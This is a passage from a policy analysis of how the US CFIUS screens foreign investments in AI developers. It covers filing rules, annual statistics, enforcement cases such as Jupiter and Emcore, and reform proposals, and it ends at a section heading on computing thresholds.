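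Most financial investors in a large developer lose little by giving up a board seat or observer. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares, Class F, so an outsider with 1 percent would have little influence with or without an observer. An investor who puts $20 million into a ten-person laboratory, however, may want a seat because it has no other way to monitor its investment, and the founders may want the investor's advice.

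A fund that gives up its board seat to avoid filing also gives up the access that worried Congress, so in that sense the law has worked, and the fund has not simply evaded it. But a large investor can have influence that no contract mentions. SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, both back Stargate, the venture that builds data centres for OpenAI. A developer listens to the people who finance its computers, whatever their formal rights. If it shows such an investor unpublished technical information about a critical technology, CFIUS may have the power to review the investment after all.

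### How many deals do parties report?

CFIUS received 347 filings on covered deals in 2025, up from 325 in 2024. Of these, 51 were mandatory declarations, which made up 36 percent of all declarations and about 15 percent of all filings. The other 89 declarations were presumably voluntary. Some of the notices may also have been mandatory.

Voluntary filing appears to be common, based on other figures in the same report. Of the 347 filings CFIUS counted in 2025, 166 involved American critical technology companies and 14 concerned real estate. The remaining 167 or so were about businesses that CFIUS did not identify as making critical technology. Some of the investors may have had to file on the foreign government ground instead, but its thresholds are high, so it probably doesn't explain most of these filings.

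Short-form declarations became less likely to be cleared in 2025, however, which matters to anyone considering a voluntary one in 2026. CFIUS cleared 78 percent of declarations in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025, and its requests for a full notice rose from 17 to 36. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) highlights this decline and a rise in the share of notices that parties withdrew and refiled.

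CFIUS does not report AI deals separately. It sorts companies by industry code, and there is no code for AI. A developer might appear under software publishing, computer systems design, scientific research or computing infrastructure. Together these categories accounted for 76 filings in 2024 and 82 in 2025, counting both declarations and notices. Between those years, notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components rose from 4 to 17, and those involving aerospace manufacturers rose from 6 to 13.

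So the boom in AI investment had no obvious effect on filings in the categories where AI developers would most likely appear. This is weak evidence, because those categories include many non-AI companies and a few very large AI deals would not stand out among 82 filings. But it counts against the idea that foreign investors in AI have been filing in large numbers as a precaution.

### The main foreign stakes

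The purchases below are among the largest direct foreign investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by publicly named investors. None appears to have a publicly confirmed CFIUS filing.

| Investor | Developer | Deal | Investor's own amount | Reported votes or seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic | Shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate, March 2024 | About $500 million | Shares without votes |
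| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 | Not announced | No seat reported |
| MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | $6 billion round, December 2024; $20 billion round, January 2026 | Not announced | No seat reported |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | Round of up to $40 billion, announced March 2025 | $30 billion | About 11 percent of the company by December 2025; no seat reported |
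| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | $13 billion round, September 2025; $30 billion round, February 2026; $65 billion round later in 2026 | Not announced | No seat reported |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Co-leader of the $65 billion round | Not announced | No seat reported |

The Mubadala purchase is the best documented, because a bankruptcy court oversaw it. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. In March 2024 its administrators agreed to sell about two thirds of the stake for $884 million, and a subsidiary of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, bought more than half of the shares sold. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. No one has described any screening other than Anthropic's. The reports also said that the shares carried no voting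 rights. If they carried no other rights either, CFIUS probably had no power to review the purchase.

Anthropic later took Gulf money directly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that the company had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign funds as a source of capital, but named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in its September 2025 round. According to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, QIA invested again in each of the next two rounds, and GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, was one of six firms that co-led the latest.

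QIA's stake in Anthropic, whatever its exact size, was far below the 25 percent of votes at which a foreign government's investment triggers a filing. The whole September 2025 round came to about 7 percent of Anthropic's value, and the whole $65 billion round to a little less, and QIA was one of many buyers in both. Whether CFIUS could review the purchases depends on what QIA got besides shares. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about seeking purely financial investment from the Gulf. If QIA's investments were purely financial, CFIUS probably could not review them.

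SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is a harder case because of its size. CFIUS rules exempt purely passive purchases of 10 percent or less of a company's votes, and SoftBank reported holding about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in instalments, which it expected to raise its stake to about 13 percent. A stake of that size does not automatically give SoftBank control, and control is less likely because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the operating company's directors. Still, SoftBank had more money at risk than any other investor in the table, and more reason to want certainty. If any of these investors filed voluntarily, it was most likely SoftBank, but this is only a guess based on its incentives.

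For xAI's foreign investors, the relevant company is now SpaceX, which took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Elon Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before the listing. The other shareholders together held 14.9 percent, so none of them could have come close to a quarter. A foreign investor's board or observer seat could still require a filing, because SpaceX makes rockets. Morningstar's list of top investors mentions one board seat, held by the founder of Valor Equity Partners, an American firm.

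### Why silence proves little

CFIUS cannot legally disclose a filing, but the parties can, and often do when a deal cannot close without clearance, as in the takeover of a listed company. A private funding round has no public shareholders to inform. If QIA had filed a declaration about Anthropic and CFIUS had cleared it in 30 days, the public record might look the same as it does now.

A prospectus could reveal a CFIUS filing, because a company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed its prospectus, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported on the founders' control and on $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. CFIUS is not among Mowshowitz's ten main points or the seven China-related points that *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) drew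 from the same document.

Two of Zhou's points concern, or could concern, foreign investors. Anthropic warned that a Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, restricts and sometimes prohibits giving certain data to investors in China or with certain Chinese connections. It also warned that people of some nationalities may need government authorisation to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States. These rules limit what an investor can receive whether or not anyone has told CFIUS about the investment. They may partly explain why CFIUS review did not stand out to people reading the prospectus for its risks, although a brief mention in such a long document would be easy to miss.

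CFIUS's statistics provide slightly more information, because they count filings by the investor's home country. When investors from a country rarely file, the count can be almost enough to identify a deal.

| Home country in 2025 | Declarations | Notices | Filings involving critical technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 18 | 23 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Singapore | 13 | 10 | 7 |
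| Qatar | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows don't help, because any of dozens of filings might concern an AI developer. But Qatari investors made only one filing in 2025, and it involved a company that CFIUS classed as making critical technology. So either that filing covered QIA's first investment in Anthropic, or CFIUS recorded no filing about the investment under Qatar that year.

The second seems more likely. QIA invests widely in the United States, and Anthropic would have counted as a critical technology company only because of something like encryption or the unenforced listing of model weights. This inference could be wrong, for example if QIA filed in 2026, after the round closed, or invested through a company that CFIUS counted under another country. Even if it is right, it does not show that QIA avoided a review it should have had, because CFIUS would have had nothing to review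 if the stake was purely financial.

### Would faster review bring in more AI deals?

The Treasury is trying to make filing quicker for investors it already knows. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. Pillsbury notes that the policy expressly includes sovereign wealth funds and investment in advanced technology, provided the investors avoid partnering with US foreign adversaries. The Treasury announced the resulting scheme, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025 and started a pilot that year. A Treasury official expects the full programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

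Under the proposal, an investor would give CFIUS information about itself before it has a deal to report. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that this would give the committee a head start. When the investor later files, officials would already know who owns it and who runs it, and could spend their time on the American company.

Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes eligibility criteria based on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries". Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* adds that an investor would need a clean compliance record, and that the Treasury would look for adversary ties in the investor's ownership, governance, staff and supply chains. Eligibility would not formally depend on a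 list of countries.

The Treasury took comments on the proposal until 18 March 2026. It asked about the programme's design, the content of the questionnaire, confidentiality and the administrative burden, and an investor could easily object to any of these. A sovereign fund with hundreds of holdings would have to check each one for adversary ties and keep its answers up to date. It would also be giving the American government a detailed account of its business before it knew whether it would ever have a deal to file.

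Another objection is that the track record requirement favours investors who have filed often. Emirati investors made 76 filings from 2023 to 2025 and Singaporean investors 61, counting refilings. Qatari investors made seven. Some Emirati and Singaporean funds should therefore have the history the Treasury wants, while QIA may well not. A fund without that history might start filing voluntarily on simple deals to build one, which would indirectly help CFIUS. Gulf funds also invest in China, so whether they qualify will depend largely on how strictly the Treasury reads the rule about adversary ties.

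For AI deals, the programme would probably bring in a few more filings. It would help most where an investor wants a seat, is willing to file, and hesitates only over the delay. A fund that has already given up its seat so that CFIUS has no power over the deal would gain nothing from a faster review. The programme would do less to ease concerns about conditions CFIUS might impose, since the hard questions in an AI deal are often about the developer's models and data, and knowing the investor well doesn't answer those. The Treasury also launched a new filing portal in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026), but a better portal is unlikely to change an investor's decision about a billion-dollar deal.

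## How does CFIUS find deals that nobody reported?

A team at the Treasury looks for foreign investments that CFIUS could review but that the parties never reported, known as non-notified transactions. Most foreign investors in AI developers do not have to file, and if they also choose not to file voluntarily, CFIUS depends largely on this team to learn what rights they acquired. Congress formalised the work in the 2018 reform, and CFIUS has had dedicated staff for it since 2020.

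### From a lead to a review

CFIUS says the team gets its leads from news reports, commercial databases, public tips, classified reporting, referrals from other agencies, notifications from Congress and disclosures by the parties themselves. Winston & Strawn's *Nowhere to Hide* describes near-constant surveillance of the market through deal databases. The firm thought the Departments of Justice, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense were probably the most active in looking for unreported deals.

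A tip from the public can lead to a forced sale. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, a summary of the committee's figures for that year, mentions an unreported deal that CFIUS learned about from a tip and the president later prohibited. A Chinese-owned company had bought land for a cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming.

In the first screening, staff consider whether CFIUS could have jurisdiction over the deal and whether the deal might raise a national security concern. In 2025, the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, to help it examine foreign investments. These specialists could help judge a small AI laboratory, whose importance may be hard to see from its revenue or customers.

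If screening flags a deal, the Treasury may open an inquiry and send the parties questions. For an AI developer, it would ask whether the investor has a board or observer seat, what technical information the investor can see, and who owns or funds the investor. The inquiry may end there, for example if the investor holds a small stake with no special rights.

CFIUS can request a filing for a deal that nobody reported. The parties then submit a notice and go through the ordinary review, usually after they have closed the deal. If they refuse to file, CFIUS can open a review anyway.

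### What the 2024 rule added

Until late 2024, the Treasury could require the parties to an unreported deal to provide only the information needed to decide whether CFIUS had the power to review the deal. An investor had to answer questions about its shares and board rights but could decline to discuss how sensitive the company's technology was.

The rule that raised the maximum fines on 26 December 2024 also removed this limit. The Treasury can now require information that helps it decide whether a deal may raise national security concerns and whether the parties had to file. The rule lets CFIUS use subpoenas in more circumstances, including against people who are not parties to the deal. CFIUS can now fine parties for a material misstatement or omission in their answers, even if no review has begun.

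The question about the duty to file could matter a great deal for AI developers, because outsiders seldom know how export law classifies a developer's chip design or hacking tool. The Treasury can now require the developer to answer before CFIUS opens a review, but officials must first notice the deal.

### How many deals does the team pursue?

The table gives the last three years of published figures. The 2025 figures come from CFIUS, and *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, by the law firm Wiley, compares them with 2024. For 2023, *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives the number of inquiries, and Mondaq's *The CFIUS Non-Notified Docket* gives the number of requests.

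| Year | Deals investigated before an inquiry | Formal inquiries opened | Filings requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 90 | 62 | 9 |
| 2024 | 98 | 76 | 12 |
| 2023 | No figure given in these sources | 60 | 13 |

CFIUS requested eight filings in 2021 and 11 in 2022, according to Mondaq, so the number has stayed within a narrow range for five years. Some parties file as soon as the Treasury contacts them, without waiting for a request. Two did so in 2025 and five in 2024, which is why Squire Patton Boggs' *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released* counts 17 filings from the 2024 inquiries.

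The fall in 2025 may have little to do with policy. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes it partly to the 43-day government shutdown. Without the shutdown, the team would have opened about 70 inquiries at the same rate instead of 62, still a little below the 76 of 2024. This estimate assumes that the team opened no inquiries during the shutdown and did not catch up afterwards.

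CFIUS identified "thousands" of potential non-notified transactions in 2025. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the team investigated fewer than one in 20. About two thirds of those investigations led to an inquiry, and about one in six inquiries led to a filing, counting the two filings that parties made without a request.

CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons for ending inquiries, so the last ratio doesn't establish that investors are making sensible decisions about when to file. Officials may drop a deal after a few questions because it no longer interests them, because the team has more urgent work, or because the investor gives up a right that troubled them.

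None of these figures measures how many risky deals the team misses. If the team requested filings for all nine risky unreported deals in one year and for nine out of 90 in another, the published count would be the same in both years. CFIUS also counts each request in the year it makes the request, so the figures mix deals from different years. The 12 requests in 2024 included one about a company that had changed hands in 2020.

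CFIUS does not say how many inquiries concerned AI, or which countries the investors came from. *National Security* (2025), a DealLawyers.com blog post, quotes the law firm Cooley as saying that about 56 percent of the inquiries it had handled involved Chinese investors and 14 percent involved investors from Singapore. One firm's clients may not be typical, but the figures suggest that a European or Gulf fund with a stake in an AI developer would attract less attention than a Chinese one.

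### Rain: a Gulf fund and an AI chip start-up

The known case closest to AI development involved Rain, a Californian start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that was designing AI chips that imitate features of the brain. In early 2022, Rain raised $25 million in a round led by Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Bloomberg reported on 30 November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced the fund to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought them.

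The sale therefore came within about 21 months of the investment. The press reports did not establish whether the parties had filed, so the non-notified team may not have started the case. CFIUS has not confirmed any of the reports. The President must announce his decisions publicly, and he announced none about Rain, so the fund presumably agreed to sell under pressure from the committee. Other investors may have sold their stakes in AI companies in the same way without journalists finding out.

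### Jupiter: five years from purchase to order

Jupiter Systems is a Californian company with around 30 employees that makes equipment for large video walls. Its customers include every branch of the US military. Suirui, a Beijing company that sells video-conferencing software, bought it for $7.5 million in a deal that closed on 28 February 2020. The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Suirui thought the deal was too small to need reporting and that compliance might be too expensive.

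CFIUS staff first tried to contact Jupiter on 27 March 2024, more than four years after Suirui bought it. Their emails bounced because they had written to a chief executive who had already left. Suirui had announced the purchase in a Chinese securities filing in January 2020, a month before closing. The Treasury was only then building up its non-notified team, so a similar deal might come to light sooner today, but the case shows that officials can miss a publicly announced deal.

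The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), describes what followed. CFIUS requested a notice in March 2024, and the companies submitted one in October. That December, CFIUS told them that Suirui's ownership could let someone gain access to government data or disable critical systems. The companies rejected the conditions CFIUS proposed. In January 2025, CFIUS rejected their notice because they had answered its questions late, and they refused to file again. The Treasury opened a review without them on 7 April, and on 8 July President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell.

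CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, and Suirui missed it. Six days later, the Justice Department sued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first to enforce such an order. On 26 May, a federal court put Jupiter under the control of a receiver, an outside manager who runs the company while the case continues. Suirui kept its shares and appealed. The dispute was still going on in August, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026).

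The court rejected Suirui's argument that a deal the government had ignored for years could not be an urgent danger. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that the judge found the risk in Suirui's control of the company and did not require proof that Suirui had misused that control. An investor in an AI developer could therefore face a forced sale years after closing, even without proof that it had taken anything.

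### Emcore: a small sale to an American-registered buyer

The government moved faster against HieFo, which bought the chip business of Emcore, an aerospace and defence supplier, on 30 April 2024. SecurityWeek reports that the price was $2.92 million, including about $1 million in debts that HieFo took on, and that the deal attracted little attention when the companies announced it.

HieFo is registered in Delaware, but a Chinese citizen controls it, which makes it a foreign person under CFIUS law. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*, HieFo filed only after the non-notified team had investigated the deal. CFIUS worried about access to Emcore's know-how. It also worried that Emcore's indium phosphide chips, used in fibre-optic equipment, could be diverted from the United States.

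On 2 January 2026, 20 months after the deal closed, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the assets it had acquired from EMCORE. The order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave HieFo 180 days, until 1 July, unless CFIUS extended the deadline. CFIUS does not appear to have announced whether HieFo has completed the sale.

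| Investor and target | Closing | Order or reported sale | Time since closing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity7, Rain | Early 2022 | Sale reported 30 November 2023 | At most about 21 months | Fund sold its shares |
| Suirui, Jupiter | 28 February 2020 | Presidential order, 8 July 2025 | 5 years and 4 months | Receiver in charge; ownership still in dispute in August 2026 |
| HieFo, Emcore chip business | 30 April 2024 | Presidential order, 2 January 2026 | 20 months | No completed sale announced |

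None of the three targets developed AI models. The times in the table also understate how long the process takes overall, because they leave out deals that CFIUS has yet to find.

### Would the team notice a stake in an AI developer?

A large investment in a frontier developer would be hard to miss. These companies announce their main funding rounds, often naming the biggest investors, and reporters follow the rounds closely. Treasury officials could read about the Qatar Investment Authority's stake in Anthropic as soon as it became public.

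However, an announcement rarely describes the investor's rights. Companies usually publish the names of their directors, but they have less reason to mention a board observer, and almost none to publish a side letter that lets an investor see technical information. The team has to ask for those terms, and no public record shows whether it has asked any frontier developer.

New laboratories are harder to watch. A ten-person company may take $20 million from a foreign investor and announce nothing, perhaps because it doesn't want competitors to know what it is working on. Many private companies file a short form, called Form D, with the US securities regulator when they raise money. It gives the amount raised and names the directors and executives, but not the investors. Someone who searched these forms could learn that a laboratory had raised money without learning that any of it was foreign.

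Some changes leave even less trace. A passive shareholder can later gain an observer seat through a private agreement, with no new money and no press release. Deal databases may miss this because they mostly record purchases and funding rounds.

The Jupiter and Emcore cases show that a low price does not protect a deal once CFIUS knows about it. The government took purchases of $7.5 million and $2.92 million to the President, and many AI start-ups raise more than that in their first round. Tips may work better in AI than in most industries, because researchers change employers often and talk to one another. An engineer who dislikes a new investor can email the Treasury. But in the smallest laboratories, only the founders may know the terms, and they have little reason to report their own investor.

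Jim Secreto, a former CFIUS official, told The Wire China that companies "roll the dice" all the time on whether the committee will call. The committee has made nine to 13 requests a year since 2022, so an investor from a friendly country will probably not receive one.

### Why a late review costs more

CFIUS tells investors that both sides usually find it easier to deal with a security risk before closing. At that point, the parties can still drop the deal or change its terms, and the investor has normally learned little. After closing, the government can make the investor return its shares, but the investor will still know whatever it has learned.

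To limit this problem, *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025) in the Federal Register required Suirui to certify, after selling Jupiter, that it had destroyed or handed over all copies of the company's unpublished source code and other intellectual property. CFIUS could order an audit to check. An audit can find files on known computers, but it is much less likely to find a hidden copy, and it can't recover an idea that an engineer has already used.

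By then, nobody outside the companies could easily establish what code or data had left Jupiter. Jupiter's former chief executive told The Wire China that he had refused to give Suirui's founder the software code and customer data. Jupiter's former head of sales said that Suirui gained access to the entire system, including code, after a new chief executive took over in February 2024. A senior manager told the court that Suirui had not sought access to engineering, software or technical data. When asked in court about a breach, a CFIUS official said she couldn't discuss it without revealing classified information.

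A delay this long could span several generations of an AI developer's models. Suppose a foreign observer attended a board meeting every three months. If CFIUS took as long to act as it did over Emcore, the observer would have sat through six or seven meetings before the order. If officials took as long to make contact as they did with Jupiter, the observer would have sat through 16 before that first contact. AI plans and methods go out of date quickly, which limits the damage from an old leak, but it also means that an investor who passes on information promptly may have got most of the value from it before officials send their first email.

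A model's weights could be copied much faster than CFIUS can review a deal. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send in about four and a half hours. Even the 30-day assessment of a declaration would be far too slow if an investor already had the files.

Late review can also harm the American company. The Air Force suspended purchases from Jupiter after the presidential order, and Freshfields reports that the receiver expected the company's cash to run out by mid-July 2026. Suirui turned down an American company's offer of less than $10.5 million because, according to testimony, it did not think Beijing would approve a sale to a US buyer. A leading AI developer would suffer less, since investors are eager for its shares and a minority holder could exit without disturbing its business.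 A forced sale could do much more harm to a small laboratory that depends on one foreign backer.

### Can CFIUS protect a company during the review?

CFIUS can limit an investor's access without waiting for a sale. It can negotiate or impose conditions once it identifies a risk, and presidential orders can restrict access immediately. The Jupiter order barred Suirui from Jupiter's source code, technical information and computer systems starting the day the President signed it. The companies had seven days to put in place whatever controls CFIUS considered necessary. Within about a week, Jupiter began cutting off access for two people who also worked for Suirui.

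Such measures protect only what the investor hasn't yet taken, and in this case the presidential ban came 15 months after CFIUS first contacted Jupiter. CFIUS had proposed access restrictions in December 2024, but Suirui refused them. The Emcore order was looser because HieFo was running the business itself. It barred outsiders' access but let HieFo's own personnel keep working with the technology until the sale.

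Most investors in AI developers never get access to the model weights, which is the better reply to worries about delay. Suirui and HieFo could appoint the people who ran the businesses they bought, but a fund with 1 percent of a frontier developer and an observer seat cannot choose who runs it.

That reply is strongest for the largest developers, which have security teams and can choose their investors. It is weaker for a new laboratory whose main backer talks to the founders every week and may help them hire engineers or find computing power. Such an investor could learn how a promising training method works without receiving a file. The Treasury's team is also least likely to read about this kind of investment.

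## Should US law make AI a ground for filing in its own right?

Four kinds of reform could bring more foreign investments in AI developers to CFIUS before the deals close. The government could put model weights back on the export control list, name AI in the CFIUS definition of critical technology, require investors from rival states to file whether or not export controls apply, or sort investors by how much it trusts them. As of early December 2026, only sorting investors by trust was official policy, and it does not require anyone to file.

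No bill from 2025 or 2026 to make AI by itself a ground for filing appears to have become law. In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, but it restricts American investment in China and other adversaries. The act is still relevant to the CFIUS debate because, to apply it, the Treasury has had to decide what counts as AI.

### Putting weights back on the control list

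BIS could create a filing duty without Congress by writing a new entry like ECCN 4E091 and this time enforcing it. The administration has shown no sign of wanting this. BIS removed the old entry only in November, through a rule the Treasury helped write. The closest attempt in Congress was the ENFORCE Act of 2024, which would have given the Commerce Department express power to control exports of AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that May, but that Congress ended without passing it.

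The number of investors who had to file would depend on which countries BIS required an export licence for. If it required one for every country, a French pension fund would have to file before taking a board seat. If it required one only for China and other countries of concern, the fund could take the seat without filing. BIS would presumably make this choice for reasons of export policy and give little thought to investment.

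Besides informing CFIUS, relisting would also restrict exports that involve no foreign investment. A developer that serves European customers from its own servers in Europe has to send its weights there, so it would need a licence or an exception even if it had no foreign shareholders. The filing duty would last only as long as BIS wanted the export control. BIS abandoned 4E091 four months after writing it, so investors could not count on a new entry outlasting the funding round they were negotiating.

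### Naming AI in the definition of critical technology

Congress could instead add AI to the statute's definition of critical technology. The closest thing to an official proposal is a sentence in President Trump's February 2025 memorandum, America First Investment Policy. It says the administration will seek, in consultation with Congress, to widen the range of emerging and foundational technologies that CFIUS can address, but gives no definition or draft text.

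The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, would go further. In its 2026 *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, it asks Congress for a new version of FIRRMA that covers threats to industries "critical to economic and strategic competitiveness", including those whose products have both civilian and military uses. AI would surely qualify, though ITIF does not propose a separate entry for it.

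Adding AI to the definition would not by itself create a filing duty, because the licence test would still apply. As long as BIS required no licence for model weights, a developer's weights would not oblige its investors to file.

The change would also make a laboratory with no public product and no user data a TID US business, so CFIUS could review a foreign investor's observer seat there. A right to see a developer's private training methods could also be enough to make a stake a covered investment, as under ECCN 4E091. But this would only give CFIUS more power to review deals. For those deals to reach CFIUS, the Treasury would also have to rewrite the filing test so that investors in AI companies must file whether or not an export licence is needed.

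The Treasury's 2018 pilot programme ran without a licence test. The Treasury later adopted one so that it could rely on the export agencies' judgement, but BIS currently has no list entry for model weights that the Treasury could use.

### Requiring rival-state investors to file

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body, in 2018. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended that Congress require investors from China and Russia to file before investing in a broader set of sensitive technologies, including AI, whether or not export controls covered them. The commission thought the existing filing duty covered too little because the government had been too slow to identify emerging technologies for export control. Congress has not adopted the recommendation.

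This approach puts the burden on the investors who worry officials most. It would not affect a German fund or an American start-up with no Chinese or Russian money, and it would still apply if export policy changed. But officials and lawyers would have to decide who counts as an investor from a rival state, which is often unclear. For example, HieFo, the company that President Trump ordered to sell Emcore's chip business, was registered in Delaware.

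The Treasury's proposed rule on outbound investment offers one way to draft such a provision. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the rule would cover any company whose management a Chinese person or government body can direct through shares, a contract or other means. It would also count a company as based where it does most of its business, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury had in mind Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.

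ITIF shares the commission's focus on China but proposes different tools. It complains that Chinese companies and government venture funds invest in American start-ups and usually avoid CFIUS scrutiny, and it wants new legislation to cover "investments, including venture capital investments" by Chinese entities as well as acquisitions. CFIUS can already review many such investments if they carry a board seat or similar right. A new law would add little unless it also covered Chinese stakes that carry no such rights, or stakes in companies outside the TID categories. ITIF's wording could cover both, but it does not mention a duty to file.

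Some of ITIF's other recommendations would help CFIUS find deals that nobody reports. ITIF wants the committee to keep a registry of all Chinese-origin companies operating in the United States, including firms with Chinese financing. It also wants such companies in strategic industries to disclose who ultimately owns and controls them, down to minority stakes and offshore subsidiaries. A registry might have exposed HieFo's ownership sooner. Keeping one current would be much harder for venture capital, where a small fund can have dozens of backers and take on new ones every few years.

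One ITIF proposal would require companies that receive federal funding to get the government's explicit consent before accepting any investment from a Chinese entity. The rule would not need to define AI, because it would apply to battery makers as well as model developers. But it would cover AI developers unevenly, since a laboratory funded entirely by venture capital would not need consent.

### Sorting investors by trust

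The America First Investment Policy treats investors differently depending on where they come from and whom they work with. It promises allies a faster process and directs officials to use CFIUS and other legal powers to restrict people affiliated with China from investing in American technology and other strategic sectors. It also promises to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI.

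The policy is a presidential memorandum, so it directs agencies and imposes no duties on private investors. Its promise to allies has led to the Known Investor Program. Its restrictions on Chinese investors depend on CFIUS learning about a deal, but the memorandum does not require those investors to report one.

ITIF's version of the same idea is a "white list" of approved countries, ideally those that join American-led trade and technology partnerships. ITIF argues that the statute treats all nations alike, so CFIUS spends time reviewing low-risk deals when it should focus on China. That claim is somewhat overstated, because investors from four allied countries can already qualify for exemptions, though few investors do. A longer list with simpler tests would free some staff, but it would bring in unreported deals only if CFIUS used those staff to look for them.

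The policy also welcomes passive investment from every foreign source, meaning stakes that carry no votes, board seat or other governance rights, no influence over management and no access to non-public technology. A Gulf sovereign fund that buys a passive stake in a frontier developer is therefore doing what the President has asked foreign investors to do.

### What would count as AI?

A law that named AI would have to define it, and the government's general definition is very broad. Under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, AI is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. That covers frontier models, but also spam filters and film recommendation software.

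In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines SI by referring back to section 9401(3). The law firm Wiley advised clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of existing laws and regulations.

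The order also required the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new statutory definition within 60 days, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That deadline passed on 28 November, and no draft appears to be public. Any definition he drafts would still need an act of Congress to become law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will keep using the term "AI" except for models close to real superintelligence.

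The Treasury's outbound investment rules show how hard a narrower definition is to maintain. The current rules took effect in January 2025 and sort Chinese AI developers by their systems' purpose and training compute. They prohibit Americans from investing in a developer of any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. They also prohibit investment in developers of certain military, intelligence and surveillance systems, regardless of size. For other systems above 10²³ operations, the investor only has to notify the Treasury.

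In October 2026, the Treasury proposed to scrap these tiers and ban investment in Chinese developers of any "SI system". WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) calls the proposal significantly more restrictive than the current rules. Rhodium Group reports that the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Rhodium says the Treasury dropped computing thresholds because the technology was changing too fast for a single number to identify the advanced models. Comments on the proposal are due on 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027.

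This broad definition suits the outbound programme better than CFIUS, even though the same Treasury office works on both, because the outbound programme applies to few countries and involves less work on each deal. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) records that the programme received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, or about 57 a year for chips and AI together. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* points out that, unlike CFIUS, the programme does not review transactions case by case.

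If the same definition applied to foreign investors from every country, it would cover a large part of the American software industry. For example, if a Swedish fund took a board seat at an Ohio start-up whose software uses a model to find cavities in dental X-rays, the parties would have to file. A broad definition therefore works tolerably well only if the duty to file applies to few investors, as in the National Security Commission's proposal. If the duty applies to nearly all foreign investors, the law needs a way to single out the developers that matter.

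### A computing threshold

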